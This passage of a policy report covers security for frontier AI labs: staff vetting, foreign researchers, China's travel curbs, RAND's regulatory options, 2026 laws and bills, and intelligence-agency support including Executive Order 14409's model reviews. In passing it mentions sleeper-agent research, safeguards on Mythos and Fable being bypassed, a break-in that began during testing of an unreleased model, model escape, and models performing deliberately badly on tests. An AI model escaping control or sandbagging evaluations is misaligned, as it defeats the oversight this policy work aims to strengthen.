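Compartments limit what a disloyal employee can take. Vetting is supposed to keep disloyal people out and to catch signs that an honest employee has come under pressure. Applicants for an American security clearance fill in a long questionnaire, the SF-86, about past addresses and jobs, relatives and contacts abroad, foreign travel, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Investigators check records, including credit reports, and conduct interviews. They have to follow up everything the applicant lists, according to ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Process*. Officials then weigh the findings and decide whether to grant the clearance, a stage called adjudication.

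ClearanceJobs reports that an initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor now takes 243 days on average: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives figures of 60 and 40 days, but these cover only the investigation stage for the fastest 90% of cases.

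Even official data on vetting times should be treated with caution. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide for employers, cites a December 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which found 86% of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate. GAO also reports that initial Top Secret clearances took longer and longer between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

Eight months is a long wait in AI. By RAND's figures, algorithmic progress halves the computing power a model needs in about that time. The queue is also growing, even before any mass vetting of AI staff. The Performance Accountability Council counted 98,000 pending investigations in January 2026 and more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year.

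Agencies can shorten the wait. About 80% of workers start on a preliminary decision, based on clean forms, fingerprints and a few of the most informative checks, while the full investigation continues. That share is uncertain because only about half of agencies supplied data. Within the Pentagon, approving the transfer of someone who already has a clearance takes up to two days. Automated record checks have also largely replaced periodic reinvestigations, so officials can learn of a new arrest or debt without waiting years.

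### A lighter scheme for developers

Getting security clearances for everyone at a frontier lab would be slow, and most employees never see secrets that could justify one. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that labs use technology control plans with vetting matched to risk. These plans specify who may see which technology and how the company will enforce the limits. Companies already write them to comply with export rules, which can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the United States as an export.

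A lab could check every recruit's identity, qualifications and work history. People entering an ISL3 compartment would also disclose outside income and ties to foreign governments, and accept closer monitoring of their work accounts. Only staff in the top compartments would need a clearance or its equivalent, which RAND's scale first requires at ISL5. New recruits could work on less sensitive projects while they wait for a decision. Anyone the lab turns down should be able to learn the reason and challenge it, as far as the secrecy of the evidence allows.

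### Foreign nationals in American labs

US security clearances normally go only to citizens. Executive Order 12968 allows non-citizens limited access in special cases, but this would be a narrow exception for an industry that recruits worldwide. AI companies do not publish the nationalities of their staff, so outsiders cannot tell how many people a citizens-only rule would exclude.

Roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to the best available estimate, which Just Security takes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That is an upper bound on the share of researchers a lab could lose, since it includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. Still, the people it would lose could be among the hardest to replace. Lawfare notes that six of the transformer's eight inventors were born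 outside the United States. The Institute for Progress found immigrants among the founders of 25 of the 42 American companies on a 2025 list of leading AI startups.

### The dispute over strict vetting

Supporters of strict vetting can point out that a single researcher can memorise a method and take it to a competitor. Some intelligence services train agents long before those agents apply for a job, and a foreign government can threaten an honest employee's relatives. In 2025, American prosecutors accused a Chinese national of uploading proprietary information and leaving to start a technology company, in what appears to be the Google case from 2024. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) calls Silicon Valley's fears of theft by Chinese nationals "not unfounded", but also describes how much Chinese researchers contribute to American labs.

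Security clearances offer limited protection against spies. RAND's examples of recruited insiders include Ana Montes, a US defence intelligence analyst, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, both American citizens who spied for years while holding clearances. Montes acted out of political conviction and Hanssen for money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore describe clearance as an imperfect defence against planted employees and rely mainly on compartments to limit the damage such employees can do.

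Excluding foreigners can also send knowledge to the rival a government fears. A Chinese researcher who loses a job in California takes what he knows with him. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that five or ten years ago such a person had few chances to do leading AI research in China, but Chinese companies and universities have since caught up rapidly. Advocates of vetting can answer that a tiered scheme would close only a few posts to foreigners. That is a good answer as long as the top compartments stay small, but managers who fear blame for a leak have an incentive to enlarge them.

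Discrimination is a legal problem as well as a moral one. American employers generally may not select staff by national origin, and may require citizenship only when a law, regulation or government contract does. A lab therefore cannot lawfully protect itself by refusing to hire Chinese nationals. It can ask everyone the same questions and look for hidden payments, undisclosed contacts with foreign officials or unusual downloads. These checks might also catch an American spy, whom a nationality rule would miss. People with family in authoritarian countries would still face more questions, but the lab could at least treat them as possible victims by giving them a confidential way to report threats.

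Slowing research to protect a secret is easier to justify the longer the secret will last. Delaying a lab's work by a month isn't worthwhile to protect an idea that competitors will find within weeks, but it may be for a method that would stay exclusive for two years if it didn't leak. Labs often can't tell at first how long an idea will stay exclusive, so restrictions need expiry dates and regular review.

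The objection that secrecy would hinder safety research is harder to answer. At ISL4, the lab reviews papers, blog posts and social media posts that touch on sensitive work, and at ISL5, staff may discuss protected insights only in approved places. Outside scientists could then not repeat experiments or point out flaws in them, and labs could more easily hide embarrassing results by citing security.

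Safety and capability research are also difficult to separate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made language models both better behaved and more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use it as an example of a method that would have given a lasting advantage to anyone who stole it before publication. A rule that kept every such method secret would have denied everyone else a basic safety technique. Openness can also help security. For example, the same RAND study draws on Anthropic's published "sleeper agent" experiments.

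Labs can reduce the damage by publishing how a model failed and how they tested it, while withholding the training recipe. They can also admit vetted outside reviewers to a compartment and let them publish their conclusions. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in showed that outsiders can give a useful public account of a lab's internal failure. But reviewers who depend on the lab for access are a poor substitute for a scientific community that can choose its own questions, so ISL4 and ISL5 should cover as little safety work as possible.

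### China's travel limits

China appears to be guarding its research knowledge by controlling where researchers go. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that officials had begun to require some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before traveling abroad. Officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank, according to Bloomberg's *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* (The Straits Times). In September they extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026).

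Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, the ministry concerned did not respond, and nobody has established how many people the limits affect. Published rules make the general direction clearer. BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026), a Reuters report, describes regulations in force since 15 September that bar citizens from leaving the country if officials consider them a potential threat to national technology security. Investment rules that took effect on 1 July also restrict sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

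The institute argues that Australia and its partners should keep researchers through better funding and carefully designed security safeguards rather than copy these controls. The argument for this is practical as well as liberal. Bloomberg's reports suggest that the limits could make it harder for Chinese firms to recruit and could push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers. American and allied labs could hire some of them if vetting is careful enough to detect a planted agent and quick enough that honest applicants do not give up.

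## Making security requirements binding

No federal law requires American AI developers to reach any of RAND's security levels, and they mostly decide for themselves how well to protect their model weights and ideas. China, by contrast, can order its AI researchers to stay in the country. A government that wants stronger security can pay for it, negotiate for it or require it. The choice depends partly on why a company would not provide that security on its own.

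### Why a developer spends too little

Suppose a lab could pay $200 million a year for measures that cut the annual chance of a model's weights being stolen from 10% to 2%. If a theft would cost the lab $1 billion in lost business, the measures would save it $80 million a year on average, which is less than they cost. If the theft would also cost the rest of the country $9 billion, through cyberattacks or a lost military advantage, the measures would be worth $800 million a year to the country as a whole, four times their price.

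If a lab's model is stolen, the loss to everyone else is what economists call an externality. Courts could in principle make the lab pay for that loss, which would give it a reason to buy better security. But a hospital hit by a cyberattack would have to show that the attacker used a model stolen from the lab and that better security would have stopped the theft.

Competition widens the gap. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a second RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), says that labs may see security as a drag on development and have even less reason to invest in it if they think their rivals aren't doing so. It cites former employees of frontier labs who described a lax approach to safety and security.

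Labs have some reason to improve security without binding requirements, because they want to protect their intellectual property and reputations. They also have money and skilled staff, and several have published plans to strengthen their safeguards as their models improve. But those plans differ in what they measure and when they require stronger protection, and a company under commercial pressure can rewrite its own plan.

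In other industries, one company's negligence can mainly hurt other companies or mainly hurt the public. When one power company neglects its equipment, the whole grid can fail, so power companies had reason to police each other. Banks and shops built a common standard for payment cards for a similar reason. A disaster at a chemical plant would mostly hurt outsiders. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site, and the federal government wrote the rules for those sites itself. Frontier AI looks closer to the chemical industry, because a spy who stole one lab's model would do some harm to rival labs but could do far more to the public.

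### RAND's four approaches

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to raise security across the industry and rated each on how much security it would achieve, how many developers would comply, and how little it would burden them.

| Approach | Legal basis | Verification | What happens to a developer that fails | Security / compliance / lightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced standards | A new act of Congress and a new institute in the Commerce Department | Inspections, audits, quarterly risk reports, government attack tests, protected whistleblowers | Correction plan, rising fines, suspension of operations, public disclosure | High / high / low |
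| Authorisation for federal use | White House budget office policy, written into federal purchasing rules | Outside assessors, regular scans, incident reports | Suspension or loss of the authorisation | Medium / medium / medium |
| Industry certification | An agreement among developers | Outside auditors, regular scans, incident reports | Suspension or loss of the certificate, public disclosure | Medium-low / medium-low / high |
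| Voluntary collaboration | None needed | None | Nothing | Low / low / high |

Enforced standards would apply to every developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power. Only this approach would give a regulator enough authority to require an unwilling company to protect itself against foreign states.

The second approach would extend FedRAMP, the program federal agencies use to approve cloud services. The more sensitive an agency's data, the stricter the requirements a developer would have to meet. But developers could decline to sell to the government, so officials who made the requirements too strict might lose both the supplier and the added security.

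Certification would resemble the payment card standard, with developers writing the requirements themselves. This should make the requirements practical, but it also tempts developers to keep them easy. Voluntary collaboration would leave security decisions to companies, while the government helped write standards, shared intelligence, and let companies use its red teams and vetting programmes.

RAND advises officials who fear a catastrophe to favour enforced standards, and those with a milder view of the risk to consider the lighter approaches. It rates the approaches on their design. Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people, few of them current lab employees, and found too little public data to say which existing regimes produce the best security. An enforced standard with too few inspectors could easily do worse than a purchasing rule that officials apply well.

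### What happened in other industries

The RAND report refers to seven case studies but lists eight, covering chemicals, electricity, nuclear power, health records, payment cards, cloud services and two sets of rules for government contractors.

Companies can't be trusted to certify their own security. In the early years of HIPAA, the law that protects American health records, the health department relied mainly on organisations' own assessments. When it audited a sample, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards. The Pentagon also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found that some didn't use multifactor authentication, which RAND recommends for AI developers even at SL1, the lowest level on its security scale. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win a contract.

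Legal authority made a difference in the electricity industry. After a blackout in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people, the industry adopted voluntary reliability standards, but some companies did not fully follow them. The largest blackout in the grid's history, in 2003, finally persuaded Congress to make the standards mandatory in 2005. The industry body itself had asked for the power to punish offenders.

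Regulators with legal authority can enforce little without enough staff. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, yet the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 and was 60 at one point. FedRAMP approved cloud services so slowly that some agencies used unapproved ones. Poor testing tools can also weaken enforcement. Independent tests found that some of the scanners used to certify payment card security missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses passed.

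Rules can also become outdated or lapse. Auditors found that the homeland security department had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. Congress then let the chemical security programme expire in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce it.

Regulators rarely used their harshest penalties. They usually gave an offender a plan and a deadline, and reserved fines for serious or repeated violations. That works when the company knows the regulator could impose a harsher penalty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke the licence a power plant needs to operate, but American AI developers don't need a licence to train a model.

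Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, which makes it easier to inspect than health care. A regulator with 60 investigators could put ten in each of six labs. But it would have to recruit people who understand the technology, and the labs pay such people very well.

### Powers the government already has

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility rather than leave it as a private business decision. A president who agreed could start with several existing laws, though Congress wrote none of them for this purpose.

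**Procurement terms.** The government can demand almost any security measure as a condition of a contract. Defence contractors already have to protect sensitive military information on their own systems, and those with classified work follow stricter rules. But these duties mainly cover the government's data, so a developer can meet them and still leave its own unreleased model poorly protected. A developer that breaks the terms loses the contract, which may not hurt much. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI into military and intelligence work. That is small beside the hundreds of billions a year that companies plan to invest in data centres.

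**Defence authorization acts.** Congress passes a defence authorization act every year to set policy for the armed forces. The act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to write a framework of physical and cyber security requirements for the AI it buys and to include them in contracts. This makes a purchasing habit a legal duty for officials, but the requirements still apply only to companies that want Pentagon contracts. The annual act can also include measures that have little to do with purchasing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a push in Congress to add stricter controls on AI chip exports to the year-end defence bill.

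The **Defense Production Act** of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers and demand information about industries that matter to defence. President Biden used the power to demand information in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers of very large models to report their training runs, their safety tests and how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a president could issue a similar one. Wilfully withholding information required under the act carries a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier lab, but the risk of prison may persuade executives to comply. The government could use reporting requirements to learn which labs have weak security. It is much less clear that the act lets officials order a lab to rebuild its network, and critics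 said that even Biden's reporting rule stretched a law meant for production.

**Export controls** are the most forceful of the four. The Commerce Department can require a licence for a particular product by sending the company an "is-informed" letter, without first writing a public rule. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic received one in June for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. It also reports that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) appears to describe the same episode when it says that government action took two leading American models offline worldwide for 18 days that month.

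If so, the department showed that it can stop a model within days and that it has few gentler options. It acted because of weak safeguards against misuse, but officials could also refuse licences to a developer that protects its model weights poorly. Because export rules also cover what foreign engineers see inside a lab, they would most affect labs with many foreign staff, whether or not those labs were the least secure.

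### The promises of 2026

The question to ask of any rule or promise is what happens to a developer that fails.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does very little to make security requirements binding. President Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and called it morally binding. The companies promised strong internal controls to monitor what their AI can do, internal teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. The Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) reported in December that the companies had since agreed on dates with the government. They are to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and they want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027 and assess whether they are keeping the agreement.

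The deadlines let outsiders tell whether a company is late, but a company that misses one risks only embarrassment and perhaps a less friendly White House. The reported commitments also concern monitoring the models, so a company could meet all of them and still leave its weights open to theft. And the companies choose and pay the auditors. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* notes that the Accord did not rule out later regulation, so the Accord's main value may be as a trial run.

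Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June, rules out mandatory licensing of AI models (National Law Review, *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, 2026). However, Conner describes the administration's unpublished framework as licensing in all but name (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* goes much further. Its first part is a hazard scale, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write it within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level.

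Under the second part, federal examiners would work permanently inside the leading developers, as bank regulators do at the largest banks. They would have full access to buildings and models, and would test during development whether a model's safeguards matched its hazard level and protected it from theft. This would address the HIPAA problem because developers would no longer assess themselves.

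The third part is liability. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly ignored warnings or misrepresented their systems could owe damages and penalties. But *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* sets out this liability only for AI in high-risk military and intelligence work. If examiners found that a lab was guarding a commercial model badly, and the lab disagreed, the proposal specifies no fine they could impose or activity they could stop. Congress would have to grant such powers before examiners could enforce their findings.

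### Bills and company proposals

Several proposals in Congress do include penalties. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describe two bills with sponsors from both parties. OpenAI has also offered a plan, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft bill from Anthropic.

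| Proposal | Who it covers | What happens to a developer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Developers of models that the Commerce Department would define | It generally cannot release the model until it follows the NSA's recommendations, unless the government misses its own deadline |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before | Fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
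| OpenAI's blueprint | The most capable models and their developers | "Enforceable consequences", which it does not specify; the government's evaluator cannot block a release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research | A federal judge can halt a model that poses a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |

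Most of these proposals concentrate on release, so they would miss much of the security problem. The American AI Security Act would have the NSA review a model for 30 days, or 60 with an extension, before the developer deploys it, but a spy can copy the weights months earlier, during training. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, yet Broadband Breakfast notes that the break-in began in such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Anthropic's draft would let a judge act only when the danger comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape, so a judge might never be able to act on poor security at a data centre.

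In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for a legal duty to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, with a yearly independent audit of how well developers meet their safety requirements. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the blueprint, Khan (2026) finds that it leaves most of the difficult drafting to others. The blueprint does not define "severe risk", on which several duties depend. The audit would check whether a lab follows a framework that the lab itself wrote. Khan also warns that Congress could cancel state laws, as OpenAI wants, years before a federal system is ready to replace them.

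The podcaster Rob Wiblin suggests a penalty that fits the problem better. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he says Congress could forbid companies to train more powerful models until they fix the security of their weights. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing weights. Public evidence has not established this, but his remedy doesn't depend on it. A lab that cannot train its next model has a strong reason to secure its present one, and the penalty takes effect before a theft. An inspector's mistake would be very costly, so the law would need clear tests and a quick appeal.

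The president, who has resisted measures that might slow the industry, could veto any such law. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. The bipartisan bills show that Republican support is possible, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Wiblin therefore points to bills that Congress has to pass anyway, which are harder for a president to veto.

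### State and European law

California already imposes some duties through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States*. The framework must explain how the company secures its unreleased weights, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. This gives voluntary promises legal force, but it also rewards companies for promising little, because modest commitments are easy to meet.

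New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. California may go further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released in November. The state would write the baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout training and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. These are still proposals, and Congress could override them. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from adding certain new duties for AI developers. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal rule.

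The advocacy group ARI (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other organisations in a September letter to the Senate that argued for such a federal minimum. They want the government to write mandatory standards and require independent audits, while leaving states free to do more.

The European Union has the heaviest penalty. Article 55 of its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

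The EU AI Act does not say what counts as adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the detail by asking developers to prepare at least for insiders and for outside attackers who don't work for a state, which is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. The duty in Article 55 applies to models that a company places on the European market, so a developer that keeps its best model for its own staff in California may be able to argue that the model is not covered.

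### Cost, small firms and box-ticking

RAND gave enforced standards its worst rating for burden on industry and warned that they could slow American developers while Chinese ones carried on. If the same rule applied to every American lab, none would fall behind another by obeying it. They could still lose ground to Chinese developers, although a lead is worth less if a rival can steal it.

Cost matters more for some security measures than for others. Incident reports and attack tests are cheap compared with a training run, while Nevo estimates that SL5 facilities could cost tens of billions of dollars. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that an intervention should be cheap or clearly useful even if the feared risks never appear, and should not put cautious labs at a disadvantage. A basic security requirement for all frontier developers meets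 both conditions, and competitors could no longer skip protection that careful labs already pay for. Requiring SL5 facilities for every product would not meet the first condition.

RAND reports that many companies with fewer than 50 employees found that the security requirements for defence contracts kept them out of the market, which is a fair complaint. Khan compares AI audits to a tollbooth that a start-up would meet just as it reached the frontier. Most of the new proposals address this by exempting companies below a size threshold, and a company that has spent $100 million on computing can afford a security team.

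A revenue threshold could miss a young company that trains a dangerous model before it sells anything. RAND would base the threshold on training compute, which would catch that company but may miss a model that reaches the same abilities with less compute. It would be safer to apply the requirements once tests show that a model has dangerous capabilities, whoever built it, and to help small developers pay for the protection.

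Box-ticking is the hardest of these objections to dismiss. Detailed rules are easy to follow and check, and a security manager RAND interviewed liked them for that reason. But a company can complete every item on a list and still miss the route a thief will take. Rules that set a goal and let the company choose the means avoid this problem, though they need skilled inspectors to judge each plan. HIPAA's regulators could never have judged plans from a million organisations. Khan notes that with about five frontier labs, the government could carry out the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private auditors.

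The inspectors would also have to test the plan by trying to break into the data centre and copy the weights, because a skilled team might still be able to do so after the data centre has been certified.

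## What intelligence agencies can do

The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so it may know that a foreign intelligence service plans to attack a lab next week. An inspector can discover that the lab's defences are weak, but usually can't know about the planned attack. American agencies also have hackers with techniques that commercial testers can't reproduce, and they study how foreign services recruit people. But much of this knowledge is secret, and many people at frontier labs have no security clearance.

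In June 2026 President Trump told the agencies to offer developers more help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships may include threat warnings, joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff, shared security research and the kind of technical support that defence contractors already get. The agencies don't have to offer any particular service.

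The deadline was 3 October. In late August, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said there were many conversations with frontier companies but did not name them, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

### Warning developers of an attack

A useful warning gives a company something to search for, such as an internet address the attackers use, a malicious file or an unusual pattern of logins. The company checks its records and tells the agency what it found, which may help the agency identify other victims.

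Suppose the NSA learns from an intercepted message that foreign hackers can break into a remote-login product that three labs use. If it tells the labs everything and all three disconnect the product at once, the hackers may realise that someone is reading their messages, and the NSA could lose a source that might have revealed later attacks. It could instead warn hundreds of companies about the product without mentioning the hackers, but a busy engineer might treat that warning as routine and wait until the next maintenance weekend to act. Giving security clearances to a few security managers at each lab would help, provided they can order urgent changes without explaining them to their staff.

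Agencies have already made some warnings public. The NSA, CISA and FBI's joint statement on Chinese distillation described methods for developers to look for, but the accused companies could also read it and change their methods.

Trump's Executive Order 14409, also from June, added a clearinghouse for software flaws, meant to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate the search for flaws, check that they are real and decide which to fix first. Such decisions became pressing after Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse but as of July had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research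 Service's briefing for Congress, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Contract disputes could interfere with intelligence agencies' warnings to AI labs. NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence. It would be safer if warnings never depended on such disputes, because foreign states would still want to steal the model weights of a lab in conflict with the Pentagon.

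### Testing a lab's defences

Red-teaming a model means trying to make it misbehave, while a penetration test is an attempt to break into the company that built it. NSPM-11's phrase "joint AI red-team exercises" could cover either, but only a penetration test shows whether a spy could steal the model's weights.

Before a government penetration test, the lab and the agency would agree which systems the testers may attack and whom to call if something breaks. The testers might try to copy a dummy file as large as the model out of the lab's network. Afterwards they would tell the lab how far they got and what to repair.

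An agency has good reason not to use its best techniques in such a test, because the lab's monitoring might record them and an intruder already inside could learn them. But if the testers use only ordinary tools and fail, the lab may conclude that it is safer than it is. One solution is to give the testers an ordinary employee's account and see what they can reach. This requires no secret method of entry, and it tests the inner defences that matter most if a state does get in.

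Nevo's proposal for quarterly government tests would make this routine. The results could help a thief, so neither a lab nor an agency would want to publish them, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether such tests already take place. The NSA has some relevant experience with frontier models. It has been using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Defense One.

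### Protecting staff from recruitment

Counter-intelligence means finding foreign spies and disrupting their work. Inside the United States this is mainly the FBI's job. If a stranger at a conference offers a lab's engineer a generous consulting fee, the lab can report it and the FBI can check whether the stranger has links to a foreign service. The bureau can also brief lab staff on how foreign services commonly approach people, and give them someone to call if a foreign official threatens their relatives.

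The exchange becomes harder when the agency suspects an employee. If its evidence comes from a secret source, it may be able to give the lab only a name and a warning to be careful. Without the evidence, the lab can't fairly dismiss the person or let him answer the accusation. The lab and the FBI may also disagree about what to do, because the lab wants a suspected spy away from its secrets immediately, while the FBI may want to watch him for months to identify the people he reports to. Quietly moving him to less sensitive work would protect the lab's best ideas, but it could alert him.

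NSPM-11 allows agencies to help with vetting, which could mean checking names against intelligence files that employers can't see. A match may be a mistake, and people with relatives in China would probably have more false matches than others. The agency should therefore investigate any match, and the lab should not reject an applicant because of one.

### Judging foreign AI programmes

Companies can test the models their foreign competitors release, but only intelligence agencies have much chance of learning about unreleased models, hidden data centres or a government's plans to use them. NSPM-11 directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, from chips to government policy.

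Most of this information goes to the president and other officials, who use it to decide how urgently to act. Developers could use some of it too. A lab that believes a Chinese rival is three months behind may cut short its safety testing, but if it knew the gap was a year, it would have time to finish. The agencies also need technical help from the companies, because an analyst who has never trained a frontier model may misjudge what an intercepted technical report means.

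Bad estimates can make a race worse. In the late 1950s, American officials greatly overestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would soon have, until satellite photographs corrected the estimates in the early 1960s. AI is harder to assess than missiles because outsiders might be able to estimate a data centre's size from its power supply, but not how good the model inside it is.

Public testing provides a partial check. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) says such reports help American businesses avoid unsafe models. Intelligence agencies could likewise publish broad conclusions about foreign progress and state their confidence in them, while keeping their sources secret.

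### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The government's largest new role is assessing American models. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April prompted the change. By early May, officials were discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI for federal, state and local government, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Trump signed a broader order on 2 June.

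The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop classified tests of how well a model performs advanced cyber tasks, and set the score at which it needs closer attention. A model that was poor at hacking would fall below that score even if it could help design a dangerous virus. Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that keeping the tests secret stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. It also stops developers from training a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on the tests.

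The NSA director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that a developer cannot opt out of this assessment and may not learn the result. In practice, the NSA can test a model sold to the public much as any customer could, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test one that exists only on the company's servers.

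**Early access.** A developer may then let the government examine the covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and one before that would have made the review compulsory. The government has to protect the company's confidential information and intellectual property, and guard against hackers and insiders. The Congressional Research Service warned that government systems holding the details of several leading models would be an attractive target. If an agency runs its own copy of a model, spies could also try to steal the weights from the agency.

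**Trusted partners.** *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, explains that the order envisages a limited release to trusted partners after the government's access period. The company would choose these partners with the government. Covered models may also go to agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A power company could use the model to find and repair flaws in its systems before criminals get a similarly capable model.

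Trump's AI order does not give the government authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

### How the review has worked

The government intervened in releases before it had finished the framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 as a result, according to Defense One. The wider problem, as former NSA chief responsible AI officer Vinh Nguyen writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, is that the national security agencies depend on AI that they neither own nor know how to build.

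Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news, since the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the episode made government approval a normal part of releasing a frontier model.

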